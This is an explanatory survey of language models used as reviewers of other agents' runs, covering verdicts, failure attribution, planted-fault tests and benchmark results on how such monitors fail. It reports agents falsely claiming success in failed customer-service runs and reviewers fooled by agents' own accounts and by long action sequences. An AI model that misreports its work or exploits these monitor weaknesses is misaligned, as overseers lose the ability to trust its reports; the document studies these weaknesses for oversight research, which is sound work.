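# Language models as reviewers of other agents' actions: reliability, failures and scalable oversight

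## What happens when one model reviews another agent's work?

A language model works as an agent when software around it lets it act. The model requests an action, such as a database search or a message to a customer, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses the result to choose its next action. This loop may run for six steps or several hundred. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the surrounding software the harness and uses "agent" for the model with its prompting. The two are hard to separate in practice, and Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates both together.

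A trajectory, or run, is the record of an agent's attempt at a task. It includes the task itself, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the responses it received. A second model, the reviewer, can read the trajectory, judge whether the agent went wrong, identify where and why, and write advice for the next attempt. Papers also call the reviewer a critic, a judge or an advisor. Its written account of what went wrong is a critique, and a critique together with advice on what to do instead is corrective feedback.

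Reviewing only the end of an agent's work is simpler but can mislead. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the test is whether the database holds a reservation. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) goes further and argues that many failures are visible only in the trajectory.

### A flight change that went wrong

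The following example is invented, but its setting comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy. A customer bought a basic economy ticket for Tuesday four hours ago and now wants to fly on Thursday instead. Under the airline's fare rules, customers can't change basic economy tickets, but they can cancel any ticket within 24 hours of purchase for a full refund. The agent should therefore refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook.

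| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the reservation | Basic economy, Tuesday 8:15, bought four hours ago |
| 2 | Searched for Thursday flights on the same route | A seat at 9:40, $35 dearer |
| 3 | Offered the customer the change for $35, without opening the fare rules | The customer accepted |
| 4 | Checked the payment card on file | Card valid |
| 5 | Called the tool that changes flights | "Reservation updated" |
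| 6 | Told the customer that the change was complete | The customer gave thanks and left |

Nothing in the right-hand column looks like a failure. The tool call at step 5 succeeded because the tool does not enforce the fare rules. This is realistic, since Yao and colleagues built some restrictions into the tools and left others for the agent to respect. The airline policy reproduced in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) bars changes to basic economy flights and requires the agent to make sure the rules apply.

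Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, use a compact notation for such a run. Write $o$ for an observation (what the agent reads) and $a$ for an action. The customer's request is $o_1$, the lookup is $a_1$, its result is $o_2$, and so on to the end:

$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_6, a_6, o_7), \qquad R(\tau) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The reward $R$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. In *τ-bench*, a program computes $R$ by comparing the final database with the one correct end state and checking that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Here the database contains an altered ticket instead of a cancelled ticket and a new one, so $R = 0$.

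The reward is a good but imperfect reference point. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can earn a 1 even if it skips a confirmation that the policy requires. A good solution can also be marked wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

A good review of the flight run might read:

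> The run failed at step 3. The agent offered a change before opening the fare rules, which forbid changes to basic economy tickets. The message at step 5 shows only that the tool ran. Next time, open the rules first. This ticket is less than 24 hours old, so offer to cancel it for a refund and book the Thursday flight as a new ticket.

And a bad one:

> The run failed at step 5. The agent changed the reservation but never confirmed that the change had gone through. Next time, the agent should reopen the reservation after calling the tool and check that it shows the Thursday flight before telling the customer.

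The bad review's verdict is right, and its advice is generally sound. But an agent that followed the advice exactly would make the forbidden change again, reopen the reservation, find the Thursday flight there and report success more confidently than before.

Step 3 is the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Step 5 is also a plausible choice, since the damage happened there and checking the rules just before the tool call would still have prevented it. But by then the agent had already made the customer an offer it could not honor.

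### Five tasks, loosely chained

The review in the example involves five acts. The reviewer gives a verdict, locates the error, explains it and proposes a correction. The agent then has to change its behaviour accordingly, which is called uptake. Zeng and colleagues represent the reviewer's output at each step $t$ with three symbols: a label $z_t$ (1 for a correct action, 0 for an incorrect one), a critique $c_t$ and a corrected action $\tilde a_t$. Success at one of the five acts is weak evidence of success at the next. Even if each succeeded 90% of the time, given success at the one before, the whole sequence would work for only 59% of failed runs ($0.9^5$).

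A reviewer can judge that a run failed without knowing where it went wrong. The program that compares databases, for example, shows only that the flight run failed. Locating the error is harder on long runs because, as Huo and colleagues note, a wrong decision at step 7 may not become apparent until step 50. Verdicts also need two measures, recall and false alarms, because a reviewer that flagged every run would catch all the faulty ones but also flag all the sound ones. Recall is the share of faulty runs that the reviewer flags, and a false alarm is a flag on a sound run or step.

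Detecting an agent's failures may help it very little without an explanation of what went wrong. Early evidence comes from *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a method in which an agent writes itself advice after a failed attempt and tries again. GPT-4 solved 60% of fifty hard programming problems unaided. It still solved 60% when it could run tests it had written but wrote no explanation of the failures. When it wrote explanations but had no tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell whether a program already worked and kept making harmful edits. With both, it solved 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the sizes mean little, but the pattern makes sense. An explanation is useful only if the agent has correctly judged whether its program works, and the agent can do little with that judgment unless it also knows why the program failed.

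A correct explanation can still produce poor advice. Huo and colleagues describe feedback that is too vague to help on the retry, and feedback so specific that it does not carry over to related failures. For example, "Respect the fare policy" is too vague, while "Book the 9:40 on Thursday" is too specific because it would help only this customer. Agents can also fail to use good advice. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, treat weak feedback and poor use of feedback as separate problems, because agents often have trouble adjusting or dropping a plan they have already made.

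However, advice sometimes works even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong, and an example Shinn and colleagues use to illustrate their method seems to be such a case. In a text-based household game, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried to switch one on there. In its reflection, it blamed the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp first, and mentioned in passing that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, and switched on the lamp. The lamp's location was the useful part of the reflection. The agent ignored the lesson about order, which probably did no harm. A rise in success after feedback is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer understood the failure.

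### Where the review goes

People put reviews to four uses, and each leans on different tasks among the five.

The oldest use of a review is the retry, in which the agent fails, reads the review and starts again. This requires an environment that allows a second attempt. For example, a simulator can reset an airline's database, but a real customer will already have left with a ticket that the airline may refuse to honour. In a variant called replay, researchers restore the run to an earlier step, change something there and let the agent continue. This also lets them test whether the step the reviewer blamed affected the outcome.

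A reviewer can also advise an agent while it is still working. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer reads the unfinished record $s_t$ and writes a critique $c_t$. The software appends the critique, and the agent chooses its next action from the longer record $s_t \oplus c_t$. The paper describes three ways to time the critique: at a random step within a fixed window, with a fixed chance at every step, or when the agent calls a tool to ask for help. Such a reviewer could have stopped the flight change before step 5, but it would have had to act without knowing how the run ended, and any false alarm would have disturbed an agent that was doing fine.

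In the third use, the review becomes training material. Zeng and colleagues use an expert model to label every step of an agent's runs and to write a critique and a corrected action for each faulty step. They then train the agent to produce both. The reviewer is no longer involved after training, but its mistakes may remain in the agent's weights, where they are much harder to find than in a written review.

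Finally, the review can go to a human supervisor, who needs to be able to check the criticism more than they need a proposed correction. The supervisor can verify "The agent never opened the fare rules before step 3" against the record in a minute. If the reviewer says only that the agent seemed careless with policy, the supervisor still has to read the whole run.

### From explainer modules to separate critics

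Written feedback to agents first came from inside the agents. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a planning agent for the game Minecraft. Whenever the agent failed at a sub-goal, one module described the situation in words. A language model then acted as "explainer", identifying the error in the plan (for example, the job needed a stone pickaxe and the agent had only a wooden one), and planned again. Without an additional module that chose among sub-goals, this agent succeeded 39% of the time, averaged over eight groups of tasks, compared with 22% for an earlier planner that received descriptions and success signals but no explanation. The two ran on different OpenAI models, so explanation may not account for the whole difference.

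*Reflexion* followed the same year and split the work into three roles: an actor, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score into written advice. The actor keeps this advice in memory for the next try. In the household game, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not helpful.

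In these systems, much the same model acted, failed and explained the failure. Later researchers separated the roles. *Re-ReST* (2024) describes a separately trained reflector whose output helps train the agent, and Yang and colleagues trained a critic to comment on each candidate action before the agent took it. In their comparison, which used models from 2024, a small Llama model averaged 12.7 points across three environments without feedback and 10.2 when it reviewed its own actions. Its average rose to 23.6 when a separate model gave each candidate action only a numerical score, to 32.3 with written critiques from the larger GPT-4o, and to 61.4 with the trained critic.

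These results support using a separate reviewer more clearly than they support written critiques over scores. The score alone beat the model's own written critiques, and on WebShop it also beat GPT-4o's, 30 points to 18. The agent cannot misread a score, because the software picks the top candidate. But a score helps only if the right action is already among the candidates, whereas a written critique can name a missing one. At step 3, for example, a low score for the offer helps only if the agent has also proposed opening the fare rules.

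The first half also needs care, because GPT-4o was a stronger model as well as a different one. The reviewer's knowledge may matter more than which model it is. Chen and colleagues summarise the research on self-correction as showing that it does not reliably improve reasoning without external grounding. Zeng and colleagues supplied such grounding by giving the reviewer privileged information that the agent lacked, such as the reference actions and the grading criteria. With it, a model improved even from training on critiques of its own runs. A supervisor of real work seldom has an answer key, so these results are weak evidence of how well review works without one.

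### Why long runs strain supervision

This bears on the older problem of scalable oversight, which is how people, or weaker models, can supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) considers "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task" and lists critique and debate between models among the candidate methods. Long agent runs make the problem pressing even before systems reach that level of skill. According to Huo and colleagues, a single run can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may act faster than a person can review, or outside what that person knows.

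Agents' runs are also getting longer. The evaluation organisation METR rates tasks by how long they take people, and in its original measurements the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same update found that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they did worse than people. Reviewing a run with no answer key also requires judgement. Meanwhile, experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work for long stretches instead of approving each step, though they interrupt more often during complex tasks, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The obvious remedy is to have a model read the record for them, but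 then they have to trust that model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a core research gap that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing AIs.

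## Can a reviewer tell a sound run from a faulty one?

A reviewer that saw only the first and last messages of the flight example would probably pass it, because everything that went wrong happened in between. So it helps to know what a model could have seen before assessing its judgement, and the easiest way to control that is to plant the faults on purpose.

### A refund desk with planted faults

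*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk that handles refund requests. Its written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm eligibility, and then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case. The final reply may assert only what the record supports. A fixed script that follows this procedure perfectly produces the clean runs. To make a faulty run, a program changes one step of a clean run and replays it in a fresh copy of the environment, so the tool results are genuine. The refund tool doesn't enforce the rules and pays out even if the agent hasn't checked eligibility.

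The test set contains 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, reviewed every run twice, once reading only the request and the final reply, and once reading every step with instructions to check each against the procedure. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B also checked every step. The table gives the share of runs each reviewer flagged.

| Fault | What the agent does | 14B, reply only | 14B, every step | 8B, every step |
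|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for an item code that doesn't exist | 34% | 100% | 94% |
| Skipped check | Refunds without confirming eligibility | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignored result | Refunds more than the authorised amount | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Early stop | Stops before refunding or escalating, and sends a holding message | 100% | 96% | 100% |
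| Invented promise | Adds a false promise to a correct reply | 50% | 18% | 100% |
| **All faults (recall)** | | 61% | 86% | 99% |
| **Clean runs (false alarms)** | | 33% | 0% | 100% |

The 8B model has the highest recall but is useless as a detector because it also flagged every clean run. It gave only 15 distinct explanations across 400 runs. However, it named the altered step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so a reviewer with worthless verdicts may still give some information about where a fault lies.

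### Recall can measure suspicion instead of detection

The reply-only reviewer could not have detected the missing eligibility check, even though it flagged three quarters of the refunds made without one. The first four faults in the table, including this one, leave the reply unchanged, so on each of these runs the reviewer read the same text as on the clean original.

Mohammadi's remedy is to subtract. Write $\tau_i$ for a faulty run, $\tau_i^0$ for the clean run it came from, and $J$ for the verdict, which is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Paired discrimination is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean originals:

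$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(\tau_i) - J(\tau_i^0)\right].$$

The test set included the originals of 251 faulty runs. On these pairs, a reviewer scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no original, and about 0 if it flags everything or flags at random. The 14B model scored +0.83 when it checked every step and +0.16 when it saw only the reply. The 8B model scored −0.01. On the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the 14B model scored +1.00 when it checked every step and exactly 0 when it saw only the reply.

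The reply-only reviewer's recall came from a tendency to flag refunds, whether or not the run was faulty. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated because the refund window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. An agent can skip the eligibility check or overpay only when it pays a refund, so those faults occurred in runs the reviewer already tended to flag. Its recall alone would wrongly suggest that it is good at spotting skipped checks. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the four faults dropped to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

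Sorting the faults by severity doesn't remove the problem. The reply-only reviewer flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the final outcome and 45% of those that didn't, but these raw rates make it look better at catching serious faults than it is. After subtraction, the figures are +0.39 and +0.05.

The zero would hold for any model, however capable, that judges from the request and reply alone. This limit doesn't apply to a reviewer that can query the live environment. The other figures come from two small models from 2024 and shouldn't be read as a ceiling for current models.

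The step-checking reviewer's advantage came only partly from seeing the steps, because it also had different instructions. Mohammadi therefore tested combinations of the two. Telling the model to check each step without showing it the steps gave no benefit on the four hidden faults. Showing it every step but asking only whether the reply was good gave +0.69. With this setup, it flagged every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent called the wrong tool. The model seems to notice mishandled refunds without being told to check each step, but to need that instruction before it objects to an unnecessary lookup.

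The reviewer missed most of the invented promises, which is odd because the fault is in plain view. In one run the reply ends, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though no subscription appears anywhere in the record. The reviewer went through all six steps, found each correct, and declared the run clean with 92% confidence. Of the four wordings used for the planted promises, it flagged a promised 10-euro voucher all eight times and the other three only once in 42 runs, so its recall of 18% mostly reflects how often the voucher came up. A keyword search of its 41 misses suggests that it usually discussed the reply and sometimes mentioned the false promise, then accepted it.

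Asking the same model three times and taking the majority verdict didn't help. Of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed, the model had missed 32 in all three attempts. A plain program with eight rules caught every instance of four fault types and raised no false alarms on the clean runs, but it missed every wrong tool and every invented promise because no rule covered them.

### What a flag is worth when faults are rare

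Three quarters of the runs in this test are faulty. In ordinary use the share might be 5%, and then most of the runs a reviewer sees are opportunities for a false alarm. Precision is the share of flags that are right. With recall $r$, false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $p$ of faulty runs,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

At $p = 0.05$, 50 of every 1,000 runs are faulty and 950 are sound. The reply-only reviewer flags about 31 of the faulty runs ($0.613 \times 50$) and 314 of the sound ones ($0.33 \times 950$), so its precision is 9%. The 8B model flags nearly all 1,000, so its precision is 5%, the same as choosing runs at random.

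The step-checking reviewer had no false alarms in 100 sound runs, so the formula gives a precision of 100%, but 100 runs are too few to be confident in that figure. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate reaches 3.6%. At that rate it would flag 34 sound runs alongside 43 faulty ones, for a precision of about 55%. For the majority vote, which had one false alarm in 100, the formula gives a precision of 82%. Showing that precision is at least 90%, with the same kind of interval, would take roughly 730 sound runs without a false alarm.

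Raising recall can't rescue a reviewer here. Even with every fault caught, half the flags are wrong once the false-alarm rate reaches 5.3%.

### Planted faults and an agent's own

Mohammadi also let Qwen2.5 14B handle the refund requests itself for 60 runs. The rule program and a check of the final outcome flagged 13 runs as faulty, and in all 13 the model had stopped early. These included all ten cases in which the shop had already refunded the order.

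In the same round of tests, the step-checking reviewer flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops but only 6 of the 13 natural ones. A planted early stop ends with a message promising to get back to the customer, which makes the fault easy to spot. In the seven natural cases the reviewer missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped there, and wrote a message that read as if the issue had been resolved.

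The reply-only reviewer flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the program had passed. The step-checking reviewer flagged only 4 of those 47. The gap between flag rates on faulty and passed runs is 46 percentage points for the reply-only reviewer and 38 for the step-checking reviewer. Thirteen faults are too few to rank the two, but the large lead from the planted test has disappeared. The program's labels are also incomplete, because it can't detect wrong tools or false promises. All four passed runs that the step-checking reviewer flagged contain a repeated call, and some of those flags may be right.

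Planted faults can show whether a verdict changes when one known thing in the run changes, and they can prove that a particular view of the run hides a particular fault. They can't show how often an agent makes a given mistake, or how easy it is to recognise when the agent makes it for its own reasons and carries on as normal. They can also leave clues that real mistakes don't. When the planted fault is an overpayment, the reply still states the authorised amount, so the record contradicts itself. In all 20 of its refund replies, the real agent stated the amount it had actually paid.

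### Reviewers measured against people

Reference verdicts on an agent's own runs usually have to come from people. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected human verdicts on agents that use websites, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) on agents that use phones, and *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) on agents that use desktop computers.

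| Test | Material | Reviewing models | Best reviewer | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-VL | 69.8% of the runs it approved had succeeded | 89.3% (on one agent's runs) |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | 931 runs in 59 phone apps | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6V, Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 90.9% of verdicts correct | 88.4% |
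| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 305 tasks, 67,264 labels on single steps | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 94.1% of subgoals judged correctly | 95.6% |

Lù and colleagues tested 12 reviewers of web agents' runs, and at least 30% of the runs each reviewer approved had failed. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train an agent on approved runs. But the figure depends on how many runs failed to begin with, and most did, so it makes the reviewers look worse at catching failures than they were. If about 30% of runs succeeded, which fits the published success rates, the best reviewer caught around 85% of the failures. It also rejected 17% of the successes.

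The official scoring programs made the opposite error, rejecting 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. They did so for reasons such as an answer being a full sentence when the program accepted only the name of a national park.

Results look much better on the phone benchmark, which used newer models and a different mix of runs. Wang, Gu and colleagues compared six reviewing methods on five models and found accuracies from 76% to 91%. The most accurate combination was Gemini 3 Flash with the simplest method, which was to read the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots. Keeping only the last screenshot lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points, depending on the model. The best reviewer matched the final labels slightly more often than two annotators matched each other. This doesn't show that it is better than a person, because the annotators settled their disagreements by discussion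 before fixing the labels.

The models also tended to make opposite errors. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were successes that the reviewers had rejected, often because the last screenshot no longer showed the evidence. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 were failures that the reviewers had approved.

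This trade-off affects how many of a reviewer's flags are correct. With GPT-5-mini, accepting a run when three of the six methods approve it catches about 88% of failures and wrongly flags 7% of sound runs. Requiring five approvals catches 96% of failures but wrongly flags 33% of sound runs. If 5% of runs were faulty, 41% of flags would be correct at the first setting and 13% at the second. So for an agent this reliable, most flags would be false alarms, even from a reviewer that performs about as well as these benchmarks allow.

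*OSWorld-Pro* splits the verdict on a run into verdicts on its subgoals. Its tasks have nine subgoals on average, each depending on the last. Annotators labelled every step for the subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The best reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, judged the final status of a subgoal almost as well as a second person did. But if errors were independent, it would judge all nine subgoals correctly in only 58% of runs, compared with 67% for the person. Errors probably cluster, which would raise both figures.

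The model was far weaker on feasibility, where it scored 62 out of 100 and people scored 92, and on progress, where it scored 75 and people scored 94. The score gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. People marked 15% of the labels as infeasible, while the model marked only 5%, or nearly 10% with reasoning switched off. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that these questions are partly subjective. People also agreed less on them, but the drop was far too small to explain the 30-point gap on feasibility. A single run could include hundreds of screenshots, and of the models tested, only the GPT-5.6 family accepted the whole record in one request.

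### What misleads a reviewer of long records

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines three errors specific to judging trajectories: preferring the longer run even when the extra steps add nothing, missing a wrong argument in a tool call, and missing a call to a tool that doesn't exist. It proposes testing for them by damaging a sound run in one of nine ways, such as padding it with repeated steps, and asking the reviewer to choose between the two versions. However, the published measurements cover only one 7B reviewer comparing ordinary text answers with damaged copies, so evidence about agents' runs has to come from elsewhere.

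In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed reviewers two runs at the same task and asked which was better. Qwen-Plus did best, with an average accuracy of 70%, and GPT-5 reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors showed what the paper calls effort bias. When the available tools were irrelevant, reviewers often preferred an agent that called them anyway over one that simply answered. Reviewers also gave credit for retrying after an error, even if the agent had only repeated the call that had just failed. Wang, Hu and colleagues found these patterns by reading individual mistakes and did not report how often they occurred.

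Accuracy in the same test held steady on inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several reviewers did worse than chance. The longest single run has just under 30,000 tokens, so few pairs can exceed 32,000 and the drop may be partly noise. By contrast, *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) reports that models checking web agents' work did better on longer runs. The two results are compatible. A web agent that is still working after many steps has usually gone wrong, so length itself is a sign that the run failed. Wang, Hu and colleagues paired runs of similar length, so their reviewers could not use length as a clue and simply had more to read.

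A reviewer can easily catch a wrong argument when it causes an error. In the refund test, the invented item code made the policy lookup fail, and the error message stayed in the record for the reviewer to read. An argument that is wrong but valid produces no error message. The phone benchmark has natural examples, such as an agent that chooses a parking lot when the user asked for the nearest one. Of the 78 hard cases with Qwen2.5-VL, 27 are missed constraints of this kind, and another 27 are runs that the agent only partly completed.

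The best-documented weakness is that reviewers trust the agent's account of what it did. Lù and colleagues describe a shopping agent whose task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It added the right cereal to the cart and stopped, but the reviewer wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another case, the agent opened the second item in the first row but called it the second item in the second row, and the reviewer agreed. *Let's Think in Two Steps* calls this agreement bias and reports that it gets worse when the reviewer is a weaker model than the agent.

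*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, the successor to the test behind the flight example. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success. Five models then reviewed a sample of the runs under several sets of instructions. Advani scored them by the chance that a reviewer would rate a randomly chosen false claim of success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64, when the agent's closing message was removed. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification instead. Among the failed runs, every reviewer was more inclined to fail an agent that admitted failure than one that claimed success.

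Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also tested in the phone benchmark, where it was right 78% to 87% of the time. Part of the difference must come from the selection of cases, because overall accuracy includes failures that the agent admits or that anyone can see, while Advani's comparison keeps only failures that look like successes. A reviewer's accuracy on a general sample is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects the failures a supervisor most needs help with.

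Advani reports a similar breakdown on AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks, and attributes it to reviewers treating long sequences of actions as a sign of completion. This evidence is weak because the test compared agents that falsely claimed success with agents that admitted failure. Both groups had failed, so a perfect reviewer would flag them all and score about 0.5. The best reported score was 0.54.

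Advani got better results on the customer-service runs with a much cruder method, a classifier trained on word frequencies in labelled runs. When it could flag 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best reviewer. Half its flags were wrong, and its advantage shrank when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, because it had learned the vocabulary of one business. False claims made up 3% of failures in telecom support, against 45% to 48% in the other two domains. The simulated telecom customer could check the device, which may have led the agent to make fewer false claims, but telecom differs in other ways that could also explain the gap.

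## Can a reviewer find the step that caused the failure?

In the refund test, the smaller reviewer flagged every run, sound or faulty, but in the faulty runs it usually named the step that the program had altered. The runs were short, and each faulty one contained exactly one planted fault. An agent's own failures are messier, and tracing them is a research problem called failure attribution. The reviewer must name the step that caused a run to fail and, if a team of agents did the work, the agent that took that step.

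### What counts as the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the decisive error its usual formal definition. Take a mistaken action at step $t$, keep everything before it, put a correct action in its place and let the later actions change to suit. Call the resulting run $\tau^{(t)}$. With the reward $R$ again 1 for success and 0 for failure, the decisive error is at the earliest step $t^*$ where the correction rescues the run:

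$$\Delta_t(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(\tau) = 0 \text{ and } R(\tau^{(t)}) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad t^* = \min\{t : \Delta_t(\tau) = 1\}.$$

In the flight example, steps 3 and 5 both pass this test, and taking the minimum picks step 3.

The definition assumes that correcting step $t$ makes the later actions correct too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake of any kind decisive, even one that the agent noticed and repaired two steps later. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one run it describes, the original label marks a failure by a web-browsing agent. The agents got past that failure by handing the job to a file-reading agent, and the run could no longer recover only later, after an agent invented a file path.

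Under either definition, the label is a claim about what would have happened if the step had been different. The annotators judged this by reading the logs, not by correcting the step and rerunning the task, as a method called DoVer does.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues built a test set, Who&When, from 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer real-world research questions. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team to suit the question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 have between 5 and 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs specialists in web browsing, files and code.

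Labelling took three experts 84 hours in total. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those until they all agreed, so even an excellent reviewer might not match every label.

The reviewer read the logs in three ways. In the all-at-once method, it saw the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read from the beginning and stopped at the first step it judged to be a mistake. In binary search, it chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake, then kept halving that part until one step remained. The scores below are for GPT-4o when it did not have the correct answer to the question, and are now mainly of historical interest.

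| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| All at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Binary search | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% |

On short runs, none of the three methods identified the step that caused the failure more often than random guessing. When the reviewer had the correct answer, accuracy rose to 26% for step-by-step reading and 24% for binary search, but stayed below chance for reading the whole run at once.

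A reviewer that stops at the first apparent mistake doesn't see whether the mistake mattered, which makes it harder to identify the agent that caused the failure. Reading the whole log at once gives the reviewer a better understanding of the run but makes it worse at finding the exact step. On long runs, however, reading all at once came within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time, compared with 34% for step-by-step reading. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the full log to choose an agent and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on long runs to 12%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading all at once. On the longest runs, of 93 steps or more, step accuracy for all three basic methods was close to zero.

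### The same test with newer models

In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with five newer commercial models (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*).

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
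| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

This is a large improvement on the 2025 results, but the best reviewer still missed the labelled step in about half of the short runs and six out of ten long ones.

The figures are also rough. Zheng and colleagues don't state how many runs they tested, but the percentages are all multiples of 1/63 for short runs and 1/28 for long runs, so they probably tested 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If so, Opus 4.8 got only one more long run right than either Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra, and the 95% confidence interval for its 39% is 24% to 58%. The retest doesn't cover models released since, which may do better.

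A high score for naming the agent that failed can overstate a reviewer's ability to diagnose failures, because the reviewer can get the agent right by blaming the one that usually fails. Gemma 4B, a small open model, named the right agent in 61% of the long runs but the right step in only 7%.

More capable models seem to be better at finding the step that caused the failure. In the long runs, the weakest commercial model found it 25% of the time, compared with 11% for the best of the seven small models that Zheng and colleagues tested, which have between half a billion and 7 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues conclude that bigger models aren't consistently better, which is true among those seven.

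These runs average 29 steps. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a newer collection of failures, the median ranges from 51 to 257.5 recorded steps, depending on the source of the runs. If accuracy still falls with length as it did in 2025, these models would do worse there than they did in the retest.

### What a small model's activations reveal

The retest's second finding concerns activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. Zheng and colleagues fed each log to a small open model and recorded its activations $x_t$ at the end of every step $t$. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on labelled runs to separate the decisive steps from all the others. On a new run, the probe picks the step with the highest score:

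$$\hat t = \arg\max_t \,(w^\top x_t + b).$$

With Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 48% of short runs and 29% of long ones. The same model's written answers were right for 14% of short runs and 7% of long ones with the best of three prompting methods. The probe was more accurate than the written answers for all seven small models, on both short and long runs.

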